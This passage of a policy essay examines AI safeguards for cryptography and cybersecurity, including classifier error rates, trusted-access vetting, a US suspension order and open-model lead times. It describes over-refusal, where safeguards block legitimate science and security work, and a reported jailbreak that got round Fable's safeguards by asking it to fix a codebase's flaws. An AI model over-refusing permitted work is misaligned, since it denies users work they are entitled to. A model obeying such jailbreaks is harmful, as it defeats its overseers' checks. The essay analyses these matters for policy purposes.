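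*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed for screening by adding a lighter first check. In one version, this check screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a stronger classifier that used three times as much compute. If the first check uses 1 unit per exchange, the average total is 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3 units, compared with 3 if the stronger classifier screened everything. The final version reduced the first check's compute further by reusing the model's internal activity.

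The final system increased computation by only about 1% and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people hired to defeat it found one serious weakness. The system screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens when a policy covers much of a science.

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with very broad safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active. Anthropic had set its cyber classifiers to leave a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Later that month, it trained a new cyber classifier that blocked one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flagged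 more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The written policy mattered as much as the threshold. For the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic spent several weeks describing harmless uses in detail in the classifier's constitution, then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In November, Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, the most recent overall figure.

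Anthropic's published policy is much less detailed on cryptography. The cyber categories it released after restoring Fable 5 list "Testing cryptographic protocols such as SSL and TLS for research" as low-risk dual use. SSL and TLS protect web connections. The list does not mention attacks on ciphers, so a cryptographer can't tell from it whether Fable should help test a new lattice scheme.

Determined users sometimes get past safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is probably impossible to prevent completely, and theoretical work suggests that no filter can catch everything.

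### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes mostly mistaken blocks if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests touching on cryptography, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones:

harmful requests stopped = 100 × 95% = 95

legitimate requests stopped = 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000

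share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier labels 99% of requests correctly, but more than 99% of the requests it flags are legitimate, because there are about 10,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

Suppose the company adds a second check for flagged requests only. It keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 95% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Share of flags that are right |
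|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks | About 86 | About 500 | About 15% |

The second check keeps about 9,500 legitimate users from being blocked, but it also lets through nine or ten more harmful requests. It reads only about 1% of the traffic, so the company could afford to use a much stronger model for it. Human reviewers would need about 840 hours at five minutes per request, and users would have to wait.

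The 500 mistaken blocks are 0.05% of requests, the same rate Cunningham and colleagues achieved on real traffic. But most of that traffic had nothing to do with weapons. The same rate would be harder to reach if every request concerned cryptography, where harmless questions often resemble harmful ones.

The share of flags that are correct should influence how a company treats flagged users. Even after both checks, a company that closed every flagged account would punish about six innocent people for each guilty one. Passing the request to a weaker model, as Fable does, is a milder response. If only ten of the million requests were harmful, instead of 100, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct after both checks. A company can't easily tell how many requests are harmful, because it doesn't see the harmful ones that its classifier misses.

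The calculation also assumes that the second check can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 false flags fall on students and cipher designers whose work the written policy forbids by accident. A second classifier trained on the same policy would confirm all 4,000. If it removed 95% of the other 6,000, the company would block about 4,300 legitimate requests, rather than the 500 the calculation predicts. A more accurate classifier would only apply the faulty policy more consistently. To fix these errors, the company would have to rewrite the policy or find out who its users are.

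### Removing mathematics altogether

A company could avoid having to separate code-breaking from the rest of mathematics by making its model bad at all mathematics. The restricted category would be easier to define, but the model might also lose many abilities outside mathematics.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model extra training on only mathematical problems. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, and another to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The table gives the scores in percent.

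| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Training on mathematics can improve a model's other abilities, but this depends on how the model learns. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model at several other tasks, including coding. Imitation taught it nearly as much competition mathematics but made it worse at coding and simple conversation. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found that, in most of them, gains in mathematics had not carried over to other fields.

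The reason may be that reinforcement learning taught the model habits of reasoning that are useful in any subject. One clue is that it mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task.

This evidence comes from adding mathematics to a fairly small model, and removing it from a frontier model might have different effects. A developer could replace the mathematical problems with coding problems, whose answers a computer can also check. But if reasoning transfers between fields, coding could teach the model some of the skills it would use to break a cipher. MIRI observes that AI agents perform best where results are easy to verify, and names mathematics and cybersecurity as examples. Removing mathematics could therefore weaken a model at other work without making it safe.

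These abilities also seem to develop together in the strongest models. OpenAI described the model that disproved the geometry conjecture in May as general-purpose. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. According to Anthropic, they also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and helped engineers move large software systems. The abilities may still be separable, but no developer has shown that a model can do the rest of this work while being poor at mathematics.

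Biological knowledge may be easier to remove than mathematics because more of the danger lies in specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Laboratory techniques for handling a virus fit that description fairly well. Algebra is harder to filter because it appears in physics textbooks, economics papers and computer code, and a capable model can work out results it has never read. The attack on HAWK used only well-known tools. Filtering out papers about HAWK would have removed the theorem that Mythos used in its last step, but a researcher could have supplied the paper.

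A narrower filter that removed papers describing published attacks might still make a model worse at reproducing those attacks. That would hinder a criminal who wanted working code for a known attack and a student trying to understand it.

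## Trusted users: restricting by person instead of by task

No amount of training lets a filter distinguish the designer of a signature scheme from a forger who sends the same words. But the company can find out who is asking. Under trusted access, it has to describe a trustworthy person instead of a harmless exploit. The person's intentions matter most, but nobody can check them directly, so companies and governments look at substitutes such as an employer, a nationality, a security clearance or a record of past work.

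Anderljung and Hazell's score roughly shows how good the vetting has to be. In the forger example, the value ratio was 0.1, so a filter that read only the words scored 0.1. Suppose the company blocks everyone it hasn't vetted, which stops 95% of the malicious requests and 40% of the legitimate ones. The targetedness ratio is 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4, and the score rises to 0.24. The rule would still destroy about four times as much value as the harm it prevented. To score above 1, it would have to block fewer than 9.5% of legitimate requests. If each misuse did ten times as much harm, the same rule would score 2.4 and be worth having. A programme that admits few people is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is very large.

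### From invitations to applications

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

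That estimate identifies organisations that need protection, but it is little evidence that their staff are trustworthy, so the new partners also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need similar tools, which is too many for it to select by hand.

Since October 6, applicants have used the expanded Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers allow progressively more offensive work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. They show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give a business registration number and attest to security controls. For Red Team Access, those controls include background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

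Red Team applicants also need evidence of past work. A testing firm can cite a recent entry in the public CVE catalogue that credits it with reporting a flaw. An in-house team might submit a redacted test report, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks. It reviews every application for the highest tier, Specialized Access, with the US government.

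OpenAI's Daybreak programme requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and how they would use the models. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a vague test that a large security firm can meet more easily than a newcomer. Neither meeting the requirements nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

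How much help trusted users get depends heavily on their tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as building exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% for members of the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Individuals can't apply for Red, so passing the identity check barely increased the help they could get with these tasks.

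Google uses Mythos as a Glasswing partner. Its own nearest equivalent is the experimental Sec-Gemini v1.

| | Project Glasswing | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Organisations, and individuals at the lowest tier | Organisations, and individuals at the Blue tier |
| Main checks | Importance of the software, security requirements | Identity, security controls, and past work for Red Team Access | Identity, account security, intended use |
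| What it unlocks | Mythos Preview, at first | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Fewer refusals on some general models, and special cyber models at the Red tier |
| Records of use | Not stated at launch | Retained by default, for 30 days on Mythos | Monitored, with no automatic right to zero retention |
| Number admitted | About 50 organisations, with access offered to about 150 more in June | Not stated | Thousands of people in 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September |

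The Daybreak total, from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), is far below the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expected to need access, though one approved security firm may protect many customers.

### The order of June 12

The US government applied a much cruder test of trust three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

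Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, although the directive did not order a general shutdown. A company that sells to the public generally doesn't know its customers' nationalities. A credit card issued in Ohio may belong to a student from India. Even the identity checks for Defense Access would not reliably establish nationality, because they accept a driver's licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

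The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is the only detailed account of the objection, and Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small.

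If Anthropic was right about the reason for the restriction, nationality was a poor criterion, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one. The choice of nationality probably had more to do with the legal tool, since export controls govern what foreigners may receive.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this, so partners abroad may have waited longer. Both models were available again on July 1, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

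Meanwhile, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the restriction to pressure from the administration. Most OpenAI customers had to wait for the new model, but they did not lose models they were already using, as Anthropic's customers had.

### Licensing in practice

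Lawfare's analysis argued that these interventions amount to a licensing system, even though the June executive order disclaims one. A developer that releases a model without the government's agreement risks having to withdraw it within days, as Anthropic did, while one that consults officials first may have to accept a short list of customers, as OpenAI did. In both cases, the government's consent determined who could use the model.

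The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the government's framework for frontier models voluntary "in name only". It said officials had reportedly completed the framework but declined to publish it.

Two cases in one month gave developers a strong reason to ask permission before later releases, though they can't establish that every release needed it. The comparison with licensing may even be too generous, because a normal licensing system publishes its criteria and lets applicants challenge a refusal. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

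Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* included a harsher view from one critic, who called the system arbitrary and suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic after feuding with it over the military use of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against that explanation, because they affected Anthropic's main rival. But without published reasons, outsiders can't rule out favouritism.

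### Four difficult applicants

A strict rule based on only one of the usual criteria would treat four legitimate applicants as follows.

| Applicant | Employer | Nationality | Security clearance | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security researcher | Refused | Depends on citizenship | Refused without a sponsor | Admitted if she has published findings |
| Foreign cryptographer at a US company | Admitted | Refused | Normally refused | Admitted |
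| Small open-source project | Refused unless an organisation sponsors it | Some volunteers refused | Normally refused | Unclear if it has no security record |
| Hospital outside the US | Admitted as an essential service | Refused | Normally refused | Probably refused |

A check on the person can make a large difference. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an independent researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who got Anthropic's approval the same afternoon, though the work had not changed. But this researcher was doing defensive work, and an individual who writes exploits for a living still can't apply for either company's offensive tier. A track record would be a fairer test than an employer, although it favours people who already have one, because beginners can't earn credit for finding difficult flaws if the best tools for finding them are reserved for people with a track record.

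AI companies also differ on which employers make a user more trustworthy. In September, OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, and it counts defence and law enforcement organisations among its users. In October, Anthropic warned that it took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might repurpose or pass on what they received. A police contractor might therefore look more trustworthy to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Both positions are reasonable, because government bodies are easy to identify and protect important systems, but some also break into systems belonging to others.

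In the Reuters report carried by Geo News, an unnamed source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. Suppose one of them discovers an attack while working at an American company, and officials then classify it. She can't read her notes or help check the result, but she still remembers the idea. The company loses the help of the person who understands the attack best, and she may take her knowledge to an employer abroad.

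Another reason nationality is a poor guide to trust in cryptography is that two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed AES, which the US government uses to protect classified information. A rule limiting access to Americans would have kept them from using a model to test their own cipher. It is also unclear whether the June directive treated permanent residents of the United States much like citizens, as ordinary export rules do.

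The NSA has proposed requiring a security clearance for sensitive AI cryptography. A clearance is better evidence of trustworthiness than a passport, because investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, which an AI company could not easily do. Some commentators quoted by Mowshowitz would extend clearances to other research on AI capabilities. But Americans can't apply on their own. A government agency or contractor has to sponsor them, and non-citizens are normally ineligible. A clearance rule therefore tests for a connection to the US government as well as for trustworthiness.

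A small open-source project may have no employees, bank account or email domain, yet thousands of companies may use its code. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for Defense Access as individuals. A project can also get help without access to a model. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative pairs maintainers with security researchers. In June it listed more than 30 participating projects, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL. Pairing maintainers with researchers avoids vetting every volunteer, but most of the projects named are already well known.

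The hospital outside the United States would probably qualify for Defense Access if it had good security and operated in a country Anthropic considered safe. Anthropic looks at the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. That risk is real where a government can order a hospital to cooperate with its intelligence services. But the hospital can't change its country's laws, and its patients need protection regardless of those laws. OpenAI's $1 billion programme of subsidised access started in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

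A hospital could instead hire an approved security firm. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the firm's staff use the model and the hospital receives only a finished report or repaired code. This is probably the best arrangement for an organisation with few specialists, if it can afford the firm and the firm has the separate approval needed to work for clients.

### A head start for defenders

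The case for early access is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get equally capable tools. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Attackers could have looked for the same flaws if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, and many of the flaws would have stayed hidden until somebody else built a similar model if Anthropic had released it to no one. Trusted access also gives professionals an alternative to models that refuse much of their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that such refusals were still a common problem in August.

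A software flaw remains dangerous until someone patches it and users install the patch, so counting the flaws found overestimates the protection gained. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Early access therefore most helps organisations that can fix their own software quickly, which tend to be large companies with many engineers.

Selective access also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that it lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security firms, were launch partners in Glasswing, while many of their smaller rivals had to wait. Anthropic had a plausible reason for choosing them, since they protect many customers, but a rule based on size favours large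 firms even if the company applying it doesn't intend to.

The same problem arises with account security. From December 15, Anthropic requires even Defense Access users to have sign-in methods that resist phishing. This is sensible, because a criminal who steals a trusted account also gets its access. But the organisations that most need help are often the riskiest to give it to. An understaffed hospital with old computers, for example, is less likely than a bank to meet the requirement.

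### Stolen accounts and insiders

Admitting more people also makes it more likely that someone will misuse the access. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of losing an account to a criminal, and the thefts are independent. With n organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

1 − 0.999^n

If each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance of having its account stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18% for 200 organisations, roughly the number offered places in Glasswing by June. For 2,000 organisations it is about 86%, and with 200,000 the company should expect about 200 thefts a year. The 0.1% is invented, but at any fixed rate the risk grows with the number of organisations. A company that admits everyone who deserves access has to plan for some accounts to be stolen.

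Records help the company notice a thief and close the account. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, and its programme normally includes human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI forbids customers to share their credentials and requires them to report suspected unauthorised use immediately. These measures limit how long a thief can use an account, but a thief who gets a working exploit on the first day can keep it. Some honest users may also object to data retention, such as a hospital that does not want an American company to keep records that could contain patient data.

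A stronger password doesn't stop an insider, who already has permission to use the account. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had put it there after more than two years of mostly useful work, during which the project's overstretched maintainer had come to trust him. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents, held a top-secret clearance. Most people with a good track record or a clearance don't betray anyone, so both criteria have some use, but a patient attacker can acquire either.

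Companies can reduce the damage by limiting each approval to a particular job. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, and admits only members of the team named in the application. It could go further by limiting access to particular systems. An account approved for testing one bank's network could then not be used against another bank, even if it were stolen. Some of the difficulty of judging tasks would return, but checking whether a network address is on an approved list is much easier than guessing what someone intends.

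### Published criteria and appeals

Any vetting programme will turn away some honest people. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and offered an appeal form. By December, it told rejected applicants they could reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps someone who has found better evidence, but not someone rejected because of the country they work in.

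OpenAI's individual applicants have reported worse experiences. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's forum, a support reply said that the process "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff could not explain a particular result. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* described losing access a day after receiving it. Another, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, had tried about ten times from Saudi Arabia, a supported country. These complaints show what happens to a legitimate user when nobody has the authority to correct a mistake, but not how common the failures are, since people with working accounts rarely post about them.

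Publishing the criteria would let applicants see what they lacked. Anthropic has gone fairly far towards this by listing acceptable evidence and some reasons for refusal. The usual objection is that impostors will learn what to forge. Forgery is less of a concern for evidence that a reviewer can check at its source, such as a business registration or a credit in the CVE catalogue. A company could publish those requirements and keep secret the usage patterns that make it suspect an account has been stolen.

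An appeal would be more useful if the applicant received a written reason for the refusal and someone outside the original team decided the appeal. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, and it would have less reason to favour an AI company's partners. Companies could publish how many applications they accept by country and size of organisation, which would show whether small projects and foreign hospitals were being given access.

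Appeals against the government would probably require a new statute, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. Congress could require officials to state the danger they have found, set a date for a suspension to expire unless renewed, and let a judge examine classified evidence in private. The Commerce Department could still have acted within hours on June 12 under such a law, but it would have had to explain why an American with the same jailbreak was less dangerous than a foreigner.

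## Rivals and open models: how much time a restriction buys

The main competitive objection to capability restrictions is that they bind only the developers who follow them. A company can vet its own users but not the users of someone else's model, and other developers will eventually reach the same ability. A restriction therefore delays harm by at most the lead of the developers who follow it, and meanwhile they lose customers and discoveries.

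A company's lead over open models is a good first estimate of how long a restriction delays access to the help it blocks. Suppose a company blocks help with some kind of attack in January, and in July anyone can download a model that gives the same help. The delay is six months, or less if someone steals the company's work in March. The delay might also be a little longer, because a restriction can lengthen the lead itself. Some developers train their models partly on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and they have less to copy if the stronger models won't discuss a subject. The technology news site The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits.

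### How long the lead is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in overall ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

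One of the anonymous sources in the Reuters report carried by Geo News mentioned estimates that China's models were only 90 days behind American ones. That is close to Raschka's figure, but the report didn't identify the estimates or the tests behind them.

In cybersecurity the lead looks longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on security tasks using an index built by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advised caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

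*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks. On a simulated attack across a company's whole network, it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so closed models' lead in cybersecurity may be shrinking.

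For code-breaking, the only estimates are guesses. The cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries six to nine months after the American companies. Mowshowitz's own guess is closer to 12 months.

Two facts about the discoveries give some reason to doubt the longer guesses. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so the work probably didn't depend on one lucky idea, although the companies haven't revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. Rivals also learned roughly where to look from the public warnings. But the discoveries came from unreleased models, and Raschka and Epoch AI count only from a closed model's public release. Their figures may therefore underestimate how long a rival would need to match the companies' internal models.

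### Comparing the lead with the repair date

If a rival will find a weakness anyway, a delay helps a defender who replaces the weak system first. The time for which a defender remains exposed is:

exposure = date the defender finishes − (date of the discovery + lead)

If the result is zero or less, the defender finishes in time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so June 30, 2027 is the latest date that fits their plan. American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as a general goal. The companies won't disclose when they made their discoveries. The table uses an assumed date of October 1, 2026, because Anthropic paused its research that month.

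| Estimate of the lead | A rival catches up | Exposure if finished by June 30, 2027 | Exposure if finished at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 months (Raschka; the Reuters source) | January 2027 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, cybersecurity) | February to May 2027 | 2 to 5 months | About 3 years 8 months to 3 years 11 months |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | April to May 2027 | 2 to 3 months | About 3 years 8 or 9 months |
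| 6 to 9 months (Carter, code-breaking) | April to July 2027 | 0 to 3 months | About 3 years 6 to 9 months |
| 12 months (Mowshowitz, code-breaking) | October 2027 | None, with 3 months to spare | 3 years 3 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI need a lead of about nine months, and only the guesses about code-breaking are that high. But both companies plan to move their critical systems earlier, and if they finished that by the end of March, a six-month lead would protect those systems.

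An organisation that waits until 2031 needs a lead of more than four years, and no estimate is close to that long. Some will wait even longer. Governments have set deadlines running to 2035, according to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026).

The assumed starting date matters a good deal for the companies but hardly at all for the slower organisations. If the discoveries date from July, when talks with the government may already have begun, even a 12-month lead ends just as the companies finish. If the lead is instead counted from the public release of a closed model with this ability, and that release happens in January 2027, a rival six or seven months behind would catch up in July or August, after both companies had finished. Either way, the pause alone would leave an organisation on the 2031 schedule exposed for years.

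### Flaws that nobody has found yet

This calculation also depends on defenders knowing what to replace. For the weaknesses of 2026 they largely do, because the government told them to move to the post-quantum standards. But the pause on further research also affects weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and there it can hurt defenders.

Suppose one of the post-quantum standards has a flaw that American models could find in January 2027 and a rival's models could find that August. If the American companies keep looking, defenders get up to seven months' warning. If the companies pause, the rival still finds the flaw in August and defenders get no warning. The pause would have provided no protection, because there was no American finding to steal or misuse. Carter makes this argument and adds that adversaries are unlikely to report what they find.

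Defenders might not notice that the lead had run out. Mowshowitz expects China would use such a method quietly, for spying, rather than visibly disrupt the internet. A year without any known attack would therefore be weak evidence that the pause was working.

The pause also uses up the lead. One of the Reuters sources complained that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to it. If the lead was 90 days, about one month would remain. The effective lead is probably larger, because the companies kept improving their general models and could resume code-breaking with better ones. But the same improvement creates what Mowshowitz calls an overhang. If the pause is long, stronger models might break several systems soon after work resumes, and defenders would have to repair them all at once.

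A pause therefore makes most sense for systems that defenders know have weaknesses and are already replacing, and least sense for the replacements.

### A monopoly over mathematics

Christopher Soghoian objects that no one can keep a monopoly over mathematics. His objection holds only if someone outside the government's control can find the result, wants to look for it, and finds it soon enough to matter. The first two conditions are easy to accept, but with older secrets, the time others took to find the result varied widely.

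In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ, worked out what was essentially the RSA encryption method. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but RSA's inventors discovered the method independently in 1977, so the monopoly lasted only four years. IBM researchers kept differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, secret for longer. They knew about it by 1974 and withheld it after talking to the NSA, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990.

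IBM had designed its DES cipher to resist the technique, so DES held up when the attack became public after those 16 years. Because of the secrecy, the designers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, didn't know about the technique, and their cipher was easily broken. These secrets lasted so long partly because few people outside government studied ciphers, whereas a company can now set many copies of a model to work on a problem.

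Mowshowitz accepts that rivals will catch up. He thinks that halting work at the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two, and that nobody will know in advance what will break during that time. He still considers a halt worth doing "if the consequences are bad enough."

Soghoian is right that the NSA can't keep these results secret forever, but that is a stronger objection to the proposed permanent rules, such as security clearances, than to a pause with an end date. A pause that ended once the most important systems had moved to post-quantum encryption would need a lead of months, not permanent secrecy. A permanent rule would keep American researchers from looking for new flaws long after rivals had caught up. Mowshowitz's reply is also incomplete without a plan for the time gained, and finding the next flaw before an adversary does matters more when a break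 would do more damage.

### Theft

Theft can end the lead in a day, and intelligence officials already fear that China will steal the American work. VandeHei noted that the companies are responsible for their own security. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals a particular finding, and that the months are independent. The chance of a theft is then about 17% over nine months (1 − 0.98^9) and about 64% over the 51 months from October 2026 to the start of 2031. A secret that has to last until the slowest organisation has replaced its encryption therefore needs much better protection than one that has to last until next summer.

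A pause limits how many new findings a thief could steal, but the old ones remain in the companies' files. A thief might also prefer to steal the model. Mowshowitz points out that the companies put far more effort into their models than into code-breaking, and that someone with a stolen model could do the code-breaking independently. A government could probably supply the computing power this would take, but most criminal groups couldn't.

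The risk of theft is the best argument for pausing research that would otherwise go ahead in secret. But it is also an argument for better security, which would protect the models as well as the findings.

### Whether other states will restrict too

The competition objection would be weaker if rivals adopted similar restrictions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Their estimate is a year old and concerns AI much more capable than people, not code-breaking. But if cryptanalysis were similar, two years from October 2026 would comfortably cover Anthropic and OpenAI, but would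 end more than two years before the 2031 goal.

China's draft export controls of October 16, 2026 might look like a step in this direction. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

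The draft is weak evidence that China is restricting the same abilities. It covers only exports, so a laboratory in Beijing could still study ciphers and give its results to the Chinese government. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

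The licence requirement's main effect on the lead might come later. Mowshowitz distinguishes two stages in the spread of code-breaking. The Chinese government gets the ability once a Chinese company has a model that is capable enough, and everyone else gets it when the company releases the model. If officials refused a licence for a model that was good at breaking ciphers, everyone else, including criminals, would get the ability later, but the Chinese government would not.

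Governments would find it hard to trust each other to keep an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose to verify limits on AI training by tracking chips, which works because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The attack on HAWK needed only about $100,000 worth of computing, which is far easier to hide. Both governments also employ code-breakers, and each would have to believe that the other's had stopped. In the American pause, the NSA asked the companies to stop but has not said that it will stop its own work.

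### Customers and compliance costs

The United States doesn't restrict all of its own developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted that Washington had debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the government's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models did not yet cover open-source models. Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, the day before the NSA's public warning about encryption.

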